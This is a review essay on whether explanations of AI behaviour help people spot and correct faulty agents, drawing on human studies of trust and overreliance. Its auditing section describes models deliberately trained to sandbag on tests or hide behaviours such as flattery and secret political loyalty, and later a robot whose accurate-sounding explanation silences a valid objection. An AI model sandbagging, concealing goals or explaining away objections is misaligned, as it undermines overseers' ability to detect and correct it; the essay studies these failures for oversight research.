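Someone who notices that an agent is faulty often still needs to find out what is wrong before they can repair it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) told 70 people that a simulated robot had failed to make coffee properly and asked them for the cause. The robot had trained in a kitchen where nothing changed, but in each of four tests the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object.

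Both groups watched a video and saw four snapshots, one of which showed the moment when the robot went off course. For 37 people, each snapshot came with a picture of what the kitchen would have had to look like for the robot to do the right thing. The other 33 saw no such pictures. A world model is a network that learns to predict how a situation changes after each action. To make the pictures, Singh and colleagues trained a second world model on the same recordings in reverse order, so that it could start from the desired result and predict what should have come before. Everyone chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

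| What the researchers changed | Found the cause with pictures | Found the cause without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object the recipe needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four tests | 65% | 27% |

This is one of the clearest benefits in the literature, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and both groups took about the same time. The pictures helped least where the fault most resembled a mistaken objective. In that case, the robot failed because an unnecessary object was missing, so it had come to depend on something irrelevant, much as the shopping robot might depend on bags. Even with the pictures, only 10 of 37 people worked this out. In the other tests, people who knew the recipe could guess that a missing or misplaced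 ingredient was to blame.

People who saw the pictures also reported more trust, more satisfaction and less mental effort. The higher trust is odd because the robot had just failed four times, but people may have been rating the error report rather than the robot, since the one trust question the paper quotes asks whether they are wary of "the tool". The results show that people can become better at diagnosing a machine's failures and more trusting at the same time.

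The participants in that experiment could look only at the moments that the researchers had chosen. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let people ask for the behaviour they wanted to see. Users of their tool describe a clip with drop-down menus, and the software turns the description into temporal logic. For instance, a user might ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle, is later no longer behind one, and finishes in lane 4. This becomes:

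lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4

The software then searches a library of recorded driving for stretches that satisfy the formula. The menus in the version that participants used allowed 30,000 different requests.

Amitai and colleagues tested whether the menus made sense to forty lay people. The participants had no fault to find, and there was no comparison group. After about ten minutes of training, they matched clips to queries, written descriptions to queries, and queries to descriptions, answering two questions of each type with four options per question. The researchers excluded two people who had finished unusually fast. The rest did better than chance on all six questions, with about 90 per cent accuracy on four of them. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the part of a query that described the middle of the clip. The task resembled checking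 one sequence against a formula, which readers also found easiest in the surveys of temporal logic.

The second experiment used faulty agents. Thirteen graduate students who had taken an AI course had to find the event that made a driving agent start behaving badly. Eight used queries, and five had a fixed list of 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. All thirteen knew that such an event existed.

In a warm-up task, the trigger was one of four listed events. All eight students with queries found it by trying the options in turn. Those with the fixed list struggled, and mostly chose the event they had seen most often. In the main task, everyone watched two clips of an agent that began trying to hit other cars, suggested possible triggers, and then used their tool to check them. The actual trigger was the agent being in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen.

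| | Queries (8 people) | Fixed list (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested the exact trigger after two clips | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

If the two tools were equally good, a final result at least this favourable to queries would still occur about one time in three. The students with the fixed list also started ahead, and part of their decline comes from the rules of the task, which allowed several suggested triggers at first but only one at the end. Someone whose early suggestions included the right trigger could therefore finish by choosing a wrong one. The first author ran every session and encouraged the students to think aloud, which may have influenced both groups.

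The sample is too small to establish that queries improve detection, but the recordings show how people used them. One student asked for clips of the agent in lane 2 above another car and saw it begin to lose control. The student then looked for the same position in other lanes, and considered lane 2 on its own, before settling on the combination. The five students with a fixed list could not look for cases that would prove them wrong, and three of them dropped the correct answer for a broader one that was only partly right. Six of the eight students with queries revised their original ideas, and four of those six ended with a better answer. One of the five students with a fixed list revised their original ideas.

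The query tool can miss a mistaken objective because it only finds behaviour that someone has recorded and that the menu terms can describe. If no recording includes a lone dog, the tool can't show what the car would do around one. An owner can't ask whether the shopping robot treats bagged items as paid for unless "bagged" is on the menu.

### Auditors with tools and time

Unlike ordinary users, experts who audit a model know that something may be wrong, can question the model for days, and may be able to inspect or retrain it. Researchers study such audits with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a language model and another tries to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues had teams of researchers search a model for a hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier games did not include harmless models designed to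 attract suspicion. Those games therefore provide little evidence about false alarms.

Taylor and colleagues included such decoys in a study of sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. A team of three or four auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging, and had to say which ones. They had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a network's internal activity. They judged only one model correctly, catching one sandbagger but missing the other and accusing all three harmless models.

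The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training exposed the sandbagger they had missed, because a single correct example raised its score sharply. But they still judged only two of the five models correctly, so they still suspected at least two harmless ones. Some harmless models also improved with training, and the team that built them had given them distracting habits such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

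One team and a handful of models are too few to estimate a detection rate. The fault may also have been harder to find than an accidental one, because other experts had trained the models to fool the auditors. Still, the game illustrates that people looking for a fault can find signs of one in a sound model. A warning may therefore increase false alarms as well as detection.

Results from auditors may not apply to ordinary users, even when the auditors succeed. An auditor can form a suspicion, test it, and try another tool if the answer is unclear. The shopping robot's owner usually doesn't suspect a fault and has no other shop in which to test the robot.

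No audit with human auditors appears to have been published in 2026, and newer work uses AI investigators instead. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could only chat with the model named the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts, with ten guesses allowed per attempt. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. A tool that tried to push the audited model's internal activity towards honesty lowered it to 22.3 per cent.

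Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence but still didn't help, because investigators used them too little, could not separate useful signs from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. People could fail in the same ways, but the experiment didn't test people. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results depend on how researchers plant the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviour will also find behaviour that arises naturally.

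### Which conditions improved detection

No experiment appears to have varied whether participants were warned that an agent was faulty. Studies with and without a warning also differ in their agents, tasks and explanations, so the effect of a warning is uncertain. A warning does not seem to be enough for people to identify a faulty agent reliably. All of Olson and colleagues' participants knew that one of two agents was malfunctioning, but only 36 of 60 picked it out after watching both play, and none could say what was wrong with it.

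People improved most when they knew there was a fault to find and the explanation directed them to it, as with the still ship, the highlighted dots and the picture of the expected kitchen. In all three cases the researchers knew the fault when they designed the experiment, and in two of them participants chose the fault from a short list.

Seeing an agent behave badly also helps people notice a fault, even without a warning, as the wrong move in Pong did. But an agent that has learned a stand-in may behave well in nearly every scene. Free exploration could help people find a scene where it behaves badly. So far the evidence comes from 13 students, who all knew that there was a fault and, in the main task, what it made the agent do. They were in much the same position as an owner who has noticed that a watch is missing. An owner whose robot has so far visited only shops without free bags has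 no reason to search for a fault, and there is no clip that would show one.

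## How often explanations raise confidence that is not deserved

The fourth premise in the case for explanations is that they lead people to rely less on a machine with a mistaken objective, but no less on a machine with a sound one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a similar standard for advice, called appropriate reliance, which people meet when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. In many experiments, however, explanations have made people accept more of both correct and incorrect advice.

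Nearly all of these experiments concern advice and predictions, not learned objectives. A program suggests an insulin dose, the price of a flat or the answer to a question, and a person accepts or overrides the suggestion. Each mistake affects one case, whereas a mistaken objective can affect everything a machine does and still go unnoticed through months of good behaviour. People may also accept a wrong answer to a hard question because they don't know the right one, but the owner of the shopping robot knows that customers must pay. We therefore can't estimate from these results how often people would accept a mistaken objective. The results are still relevant because they show how people respond when a machine offers reasons and they have to choose between accepting them and checking.

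### Why reasons might persuade people of almost anything

A person who can explain a decision usually knows something about it, so listeners may take any explanation as a sign of competence. This misleads them when a machine can produce a fluent explanation for any output, right or wrong. Reading an explanation is also much less work than checking the output.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat the choice as a matter of costs and benefits. A person can accept the output, do the task alone, or check the output, perhaps with help from the explanation. In a simplified version of their account, let q be the chance that the output is wrong, as the person sees it, L the loss from accepting a wrong output, and k the cost of checking. If a check always finds the mistake, checking is worthwhile when

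q × L > k

Suppose a wrong output takes 30 minutes to fix, and a person thinks one output in ten is wrong. The person then expects to lose an average of 3 minutes per output by accepting without checking, so a 5-minute check isn't worthwhile. An explanation that shortens the check to 1 minute makes it worthwhile. But an explanation can also make the output look more reliable. If it persuades the person that only one output in 50 is wrong, the expected loss falls to 0.6 minutes, and even a 1-minute check no longer seems worthwhile.

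On this account, whether explanations increase or reduce overreliance depends on which effect is larger. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predict that people will check more when a correct decision is worth more to them. Most participants in these experiments earned a few dollars, so an owner who might face a theft charge could well be more careful.

### Empty and misleading explanations

If simply having an explanation raises trust, an explanation without content should raise it too. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She disliked salad and preferred to avoid it if that did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

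One group saw no explanations. A second saw real ones, which described what the app calculated and how certain it was. The third saw empty ones, such as a request for the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
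| Agreed that they felt they understood its processing and results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people felt they understood an algorithm they had learned nothing about, so their confidence was clearly unwarranted. It is less clear that choosing the salad was a mistake. The app prioritized the mother's goal over her tastes, but she did want to lose weight. The empty explanation also told people that the recommended meal would give them the best result. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to the presence of an explanation. The groups were small, and all the participants had a background in information technology.

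Other experiments suggest that explanations don't always raise undeserved confidence. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people an AI's predictions and asked them whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants also saw plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. They were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuitions. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them. So a poor explanation can lower trust. But people's estimates followed the quality of the explanations instead of the accuracy of the classifier, which is not the calibration that the fourth premise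 requires.

A misleading explanation can give people undeserved confidence in a model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The students objected most clearly to race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then trained a model that used both, and wrote three summaries of it as lists of if-then rules. Each summary matched the model's predictions in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

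| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules, which use race and gender | 9.1% |
| A summary that mentions race and gender | 10% |
| A summary that leaves out race and gender | 70% |
| A summary that leaves them out and adds facts the students wanted, such as missed court dates | 88% |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how people judge a learned objective, because the students judged a whole set of rules that a machine had learned, and the fault was that the rules broke a norm. Nearly everyone rejected the model when the rules named the forbidden facts, but most people approved the same model when the summary omitted them. Earlier questions about which facts to forbid had probably prompted the students to think about race and gender, so people who weren't asked those questions might have missed them more often. With about ten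 students in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is very large. Nobody judged the model without seeing any rules, so the experiment can't show whether a misleading summary is worse than none.

A summary can match a model's predictions closely and still leave out what the model uses, because other facts can predict the same answers. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a case in which two quantities, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. The model answers "yes" whenever x₂ is at least zero, but the summary states that it answers "yes" whenever x₁ is at least zero. Because the quantities are equal, the summary predicts every answer correctly even though the model doesn't use x₁.

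The shopping robot that learned "bagged" instead of "bought" fits this pattern. A summary stating that it leaves only with things it has bought would match its behaviour in the shop where it learned, so a developer who tested the summary against recordings from that shop would find no errors. The owner would read the rule they hoped for.

Being able to ask questions may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore several summaries of the biased model, including ones that split defendants by race or gender, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the students already knew which facts to ask about.

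### When people receive wrong advice

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of explanation for advice about insulin doses. Rule-based explanations gave the threshold that decided the advice, such as a temperature. Example-based explanations described a similar past situation in which the same advice was right, and another in which different advice was right. The 45 participants did not have diabetes and imagined themselves as patients. In 18 practice cases they learned whether each decision was correct, so they found out that the advice was sometimes wrong. They then made 30 more decisions. The advice was correct two thirds of the time.

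People given either kind of explanation followed the advice more often than people given none, but their decisions were not reliably more accurate. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that the explanations seemed to persuade people even when the advice was wrong. That is likely, because accuracy would normally have risen if people had followed more of the right advice and no more of the wrong advice. But the paper does not report separately how often people followed right and wrong advice. The increase in following advice was also fragile for rule-based explanations (p = 0.049), and the analysis excluded one person in that group who had followed only a third of the advice.

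In a companion experiment, another 45 people tried to work out how a similar system behaved. Those given rule-based explanations could more often name the factor that determined its advice, but they were not reliably better at predicting the advice. They still rated their understanding higher than people without explanations did. Across all participants, these ratings had essentially no correlation (−0.01) with how well people predicted the advice.

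Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* why earlier studies often reached more favourable conclusions. In the experiments they reviewed, explanations raised people's accuracy, but the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone managed 87 per cent. People would have improved by deferring to the AI more often, so the gain was not evidence that explanations helped them spot its mistakes.

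They therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as unaided people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks and kept about 100 in each group. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. In the third, they answered reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short argument for the answer. In the review tasks, people learned after every review whether they had been right, so they could see that the AI made mistakes.

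Explanations did not reliably change overall accuracy. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89 per cent without explanations and 88 per cent with the most influential words highlighted. But explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, and to lower it when the AI was wrong about beer reviews or test questions. These comparisons depend on few AI mistakes, 8 in the 50 beer reviews and 7 in the 20 test questions.

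Explanations had the opposite effect for book reviews. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation were about 5 per cent more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise these mistakes unaided, and learned to discount the AI after seeing several.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people more cautious when the AI's confidence was low by showing them reasons for its second choice as well as its first. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. Some may have doubted the AI without being able to work out the right answer themselves.

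Transparency can also make mistakes harder to notice, even when it doesn't persuade anyone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and in some versions included six more items. Others saw only its predictions. To test whether people noticed mistakes, the experiments included flats with one bedroom and two or three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because its formula ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

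The fault was therefore visible in the formula, as it might be in a table of reward weights. Yet in the first two experiments, people who could see the formula moved less far from the model's price for the three-bathroom flat than people who could not. They understood the model in one sense, since those shown the short formula were the best at predicting its prices, but they did not use that understanding to correct it.

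In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they learned anything about the model, and seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a message in red about the flat's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again reduced correction among participants who did not see this message, but it made no reliable difference among those who did.

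Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably distracted people from the flat itself. If so, designers should direct people to the unusual case. Making explanations less persuasive would be the remedy if the problem were persuasion. The red message did direct people to the unusual case, but only because the researchers knew which flats were unusual.

### Answers from language models

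Nobody appears to have repeated the diet, bail or flat-price experiments with current systems. The closest studies test how much people rely on language models, which usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons support the answer but may not describe how the model reached it, so they are more like justifications than descriptions of a learned objective.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people to answer eight factual questions each, with help from a model the researchers called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants were not asked to look for faults in it. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers had prepared all the responses in 2024 with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language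 models.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points when there were no sources, and by 8.7 points when there were. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, explanations also raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, while the share of people who gave the right answer fell from 21.8 to 17.2 per cent. The share who said they would ask a follow-up question dropped from 65 to 28 per cent. For a learned objective, this drop may be the most worrying effect, because people who stop asking questions won't ask the one that would reveal the mistake.

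Even without explanations, people agreed with wrong answers very often, and more often than with right ones. This reflects the choice of questions, since the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also reports that, on questions where the model's confidence was low, people who saw its output directly adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People can over-rely on AI without explanations, though explanations may make the problem somewhat worse.

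A more recent experiment allows a fuller comparison of right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants saw plain-language explanations. Half, assigned independently, saw the two assessments behind the advice, one based on photographs of the car and the other on its specifications.

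Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share of wrong advice that they followed rose from 60.0 to 62.3 per cent, which could easily be chance. That looks like a modest success, but the increase for correct advice was not reliably larger than the increase for wrong advice either. Signal detection measures help to separate ability from willingness. They compare the group that saw only the advice with the group that saw both the explanations and the separate assessments:

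| | Advice only | Explanations and separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (detection rate) | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct advice rejected (false alarm rate) | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Response criterion, c | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published rates and assume, as before, that correct and wrong advice produce bell curves of equal width. The pattern is almost the same as in the earlier worked example with invented reviewers. People in both groups were poor at telling wrong advice from right, and the extra information mainly made them more willing to accept advice. Overall accuracy still rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent because most of the advice was right. At these rates, the extra information would have raised accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 47 per cent of the time.

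When the separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, people who saw them rejected only 25.0 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5 per cent for people who did not. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them had no effect. Yet the researchers had arranged the cars so that the advice was right equally often in both situations. Both assessments also came from the same underlying model, so they could share its errors. Similarly, if a robot's rule summary and its justification both derive from the same mistaken objective, their agreement is no evidence that the objective is sound.

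### When the explanation makes checking cheap

The strongest objection to this evidence is that researchers have mostly tested explanations that were useless for checking the AI's answer. A person who knows which words influenced an AI's verdict on a beer review still has to read the review to judge whether it is positive. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, overreliance should not fall if an explanation doesn't reduce the effort of checking.

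Five experiments with 731 people tested the account. An AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to that exit. In a large maze, tracing a highlighted path is far easier than finding one. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were harder to follow. Participants practised with feedback, and the instructions emphasised that they could reject a suggestion.

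People relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanations made the suggestions easier to check. This is direct evidence that explanations don't always increase overreliance, although the practice and instructions may have made participants more willing to reject a suggestion than ordinary users would be.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions based on AI advice only so far as they let people verify the advice. They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation made this possible. In all five where it did, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without explanations, when people saw only the AI's answers and its confidence.

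The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made the classification themselves, and verification is a matter of degree. Two of the five successes also used interactive explanations, which may help for other reasons. Outperforming both partners usually requires rejecting some wrong advice, but it is a different outcome from rejecting more of it.

Kim and colleagues' results fit the argument reasonably well. Sources gave people a way to check answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

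Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3 per cent when it did not. Readers would get fewer of these clues that an answer is wrong from a model that writes more consistently.

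Easy checking therefore helps people catch a mistake only if the mistake shows up in what they check. Mistakes were always visible in the maze because the researchers made every wrong path cross a wall. The misleading summaries of the bail model left the mistake out, so students could not have found it there however carefully they read.

Explanations can make it easy to confirm a known fault in a learned objective, but not to confirm that it has none. Fok and Weld compare a highlighted path through a maze to a certificate in computer science, a short proof that is quick to check even if it was hard to find. One valid path proves that the maze has a way out. Similarly, a clip of the robot leaving with an unpaid watch proves that its objective is mistaken, and its owner can check the clip in seconds. But, as with written rules, good examples can't prove that the objective is sound.

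Fok and Weld limit their argument to advice on individual cases. They accept that explanations of how an AI reasons may be useful for debugging it or predicting how it will behave in new situations, which is closer to what a robot's owner needs. Explanations helped people with the blind Space Invaders agent and the coffee-making robot, which supports that exception, although in both cases people already knew something was wrong.

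### Counting the outcomes

The table below shows how explanations affected people's acceptance of wrong outputs. For the flats, "raised" means people stayed closer to the model's excessive price. For the test questions, it means people gave fewer right answers when the AI was wrong.

| Experiment | People | Wrong outputs | Acceptance of wrong outputs with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues, insulin advice | 45 | A third of the advice | Unclear: overall acceptance rose |
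| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | About 100 per group | 8 of 50 | Raised |
| Same study, test questions | About 100 per group | 7 of 20 | Raised |
| Same study, book reviews | About 100 per group | 8 of 50 | Lowered |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first experiment | 1,250 | Prices of two unusual flats | Raised for the more unusual flat |
| Same study, second experiment | 750 | Same | Raised for the more unusual flat |
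| Same study, third experiment | 999 | Same | Unchanged |
| Same study, fourth experiment, no alert | 397 | Prices of two unusual flats | Raised |
| Same study, fourth experiment, with alert | 403 | Same | Unchanged |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani, bail model | 41 | One biased model | Unclear: no group without rules |
| Eiband and colleagues, diet app | 30 | One unwelcome meal | Raised |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 308 | Half of the answers | Raised |
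| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | 240 | A quarter of the advice | Unchanged |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | 731 in five experiments | A fifth of the suggestions | Lowered where checking was cheap |

Explanations raised acceptance of wrong outputs in seven of the 14 rows, left it unchanged in three, lowered it in two and had an unclear effect in the other two. "Unchanged" means the researchers found no reliable difference, so a small effect in either direction is still possible.

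The count depends heavily on how the studies are divided into rows, so it doesn't show that explanations cause overreliance half the time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study takes up five rows, while the five maze experiments share one. Of the eight studies, only two found an unqualified rise in overreliance.

The results also depend on the test items the researchers chose. Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues picked flats that their formula was bound to misprice, and Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong path had a visible flaw. Other items could have made the effects larger, smaller or reversed. Publication adds a bias whose direction is hard to guess. Surprising findings that explanations backfire attract attention, but so do new kinds of explanation that work, and small experiments that find nothing may never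 be published.

A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments, could deal with some of these problems. Mishra and colleagues cite one that found that people performed better with AI assistance, but no better when explanations were added to the AI's predictions. Another, of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Both concern overall performance, which can stay level while people accept more of both the right and the wrong advice, as it did with the beer reviews.

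## Whether explanations lead people to correct the machine, or only themselves

The fifth premise in the case for explanations is that people correct the machine's mistaken objective. A person who notices the mistake and merely stops trusting the machine leaves the objective unchanged. An explanation can also end a disagreement between a person and a machine by changing what the person believes. If the machine's objective is mistaken, it then stays uncorrected, and the person no longer objects to it.

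Sometimes the person needs correcting, not the machine. If the shopping robot's owner complains that it took the long way home because they don't know a bridge is closed, telling them about the bridge is the right fix. If the owner complains that it left without paying, the robot's rules have to change. *REVEALE*, an early version of Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's 2023 paper on reward repair, contrasts work that improves people's understanding of a reward function with its own aim of correcting the machine's. The evidence is divided in much the same way. Most of the experiments with real people involved machines that were right, while researchers have mostly tested methods for correcting mistaken machines on simulated users.

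### Changing the person's picture until the plan looks best

A planner is a program that looks for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, pointed out that planners usually explained a plan in terms of their own model of the task, which helps little if the person has a different model in mind. Their alternative, model reconciliation, treats an explanation as a set of changes to the person's model. It has four steps:

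1. The machine finds the best plan according to its own model.
2. It checks how that plan looks in the person's model, or in its estimate of that model. If another plan looks better there, the person will probably find the machine's choice puzzling.
3. It lists the differences between the two models.
4. It searches for the smallest set of differences that would make its plan look best if the person accepted them.

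Call the plan π, the person's model H and the changes E. The method looks for the smallest E for which

cost of π in (H + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (H + E)

The standard example is a robot searching a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on an old map. Suppose rubble blocks a corridor, so the robot takes a longer route. A door on the other side of the building has also jammed. The robot tells the commander about the rubble but not the door, because the rubble alone is enough to make its route look sensible.

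In a follow-up, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people. First, 22 students played the robot and marked up a teammate's outdated map to justify 12 plans. Most marked every difference between the maps, but when the researchers asked them to give as little information as possible, most marked only the smallest set needed to justify the plan. The method therefore resembles how people explain their own plans when they and their listener want the same thing.

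In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw a plan for each of 12 maps and judged whether it was the best possible or merely workable. A correct verdict earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. They could ask for an explanation, which deducted 5 points. There was no comparison group without that option. The researchers warned participants that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, although none of the plans was impossible.

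People who asked for an explanation usually reached the right verdict, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. That trust was deserved, because the robot had an accurate map and shared the commander's goal. After an explanation, the right verdict was usually that the plan was the best possible, so someone who believed everything the robot told them would have scored well. The experiment shows that people can update a map from such explanations, but not whether they would resist a bad goal, because the robot never had one. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still cites this line of work as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans.

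*Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) applied a similar idea to the rules of a game. In its experiment, 26 people each solved a coloured-block version of Sudoku with a robot arm. The robot inferred from a player's moves which part of the game's reward function they had overlooked. When players were about to place a block that would make the puzzle impossible, the robot warned ten of them only that the move would fail. It gave another ten the same warning and also named the rule they would end up breaking. The other six made no such mistake.

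Eight of the ten games in which the robot gave warnings without reasons ended early because the player went ahead anyway, compared with two of the ten in which it gave reasons. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. Several players who heard no reasons said they had not believed the robot.

The reasons helped because the robot was right. It had learned every solution in advance, and the method assumes the machine knows the true reward function. If the robot had misunderstood the rules, its reasons might have persuaded players to give up good moves. One player recalled the robot explaining why a move was wrong "even though it was the right move", and found the robot easy to trust once it gave reasons. The player presumably meant that the move had looked right, but a robot with a mistaken objective could have left a player with the same impression.

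### How the procedure can defeat a sound objection

In Chakraborti and colleagues' experiments, the person's model differed from the machine's only in the map. But a model in their sense also includes the machine's goals, and they note that the algorithm treats all differences alike. Its explanations change the person's model even when the machine's is wrong.

Suppose the shopping robot has learned to treat anything in a bag as paid for. It puts a watch in a free bag and walks out. Its owner, following the trip from home, asks why it didn't go to the till. Walking out takes 1 minute, the till adds 5, and both the robot's model and the owner's assign a penalty of 100 to leaving with an unpaid item. The robot's model differs from the owner's only in listing the watch as paid for and the lift as out of order. The lift doesn't affect the choice, so the smallest sufficient explanation is "The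 watch is already paid for."

| Plan | Cost in the owner's model before | Cost after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight out | 101 | 1 |
| Go to the till first | 6 | 6 |

The explanation meets the formal requirement because it makes the robot's plan look best to the owner. It also matches the robot's own model, so the robot isn't lying in any ordinary sense. But the owner was right to object, and an owner who can't see the till has no obvious reason to keep objecting.

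Defenders of model reconciliation could reply that it changes only what people think the machine is pursuing, not what they want themselves. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) does define the person's model as an estimate of the robot's. If the robot had explained that it incurs a penalty only for leaving with unbagged items, the owner would have learned exactly what was wrong. So model reconciliation can expose a mistaken goal when the list of differences describes the goal accurately. In the example, the designers had labelled the learned feature "paid for", so the mistake appeared as a fact about the watch. Even that explanation about unbagged items would not have changed the robot's rules, because no step of the procedure does so.

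### When people question the plan

Letting people propose alternatives gives them more say. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions about them. In 151 of these, people asked why the planner had done one thing rather than another. The most common kind of question, with 75 examples, was why a plan included a particular action at all.

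Their system answers a question by turning it into a constraint. For example, "Why didn't you go to the till?" becomes a requirement that the plan include a visit to the till. The planner solves the problem again under that requirement, and the person compares the two plans. The person can then add more constraints or start again from the original.

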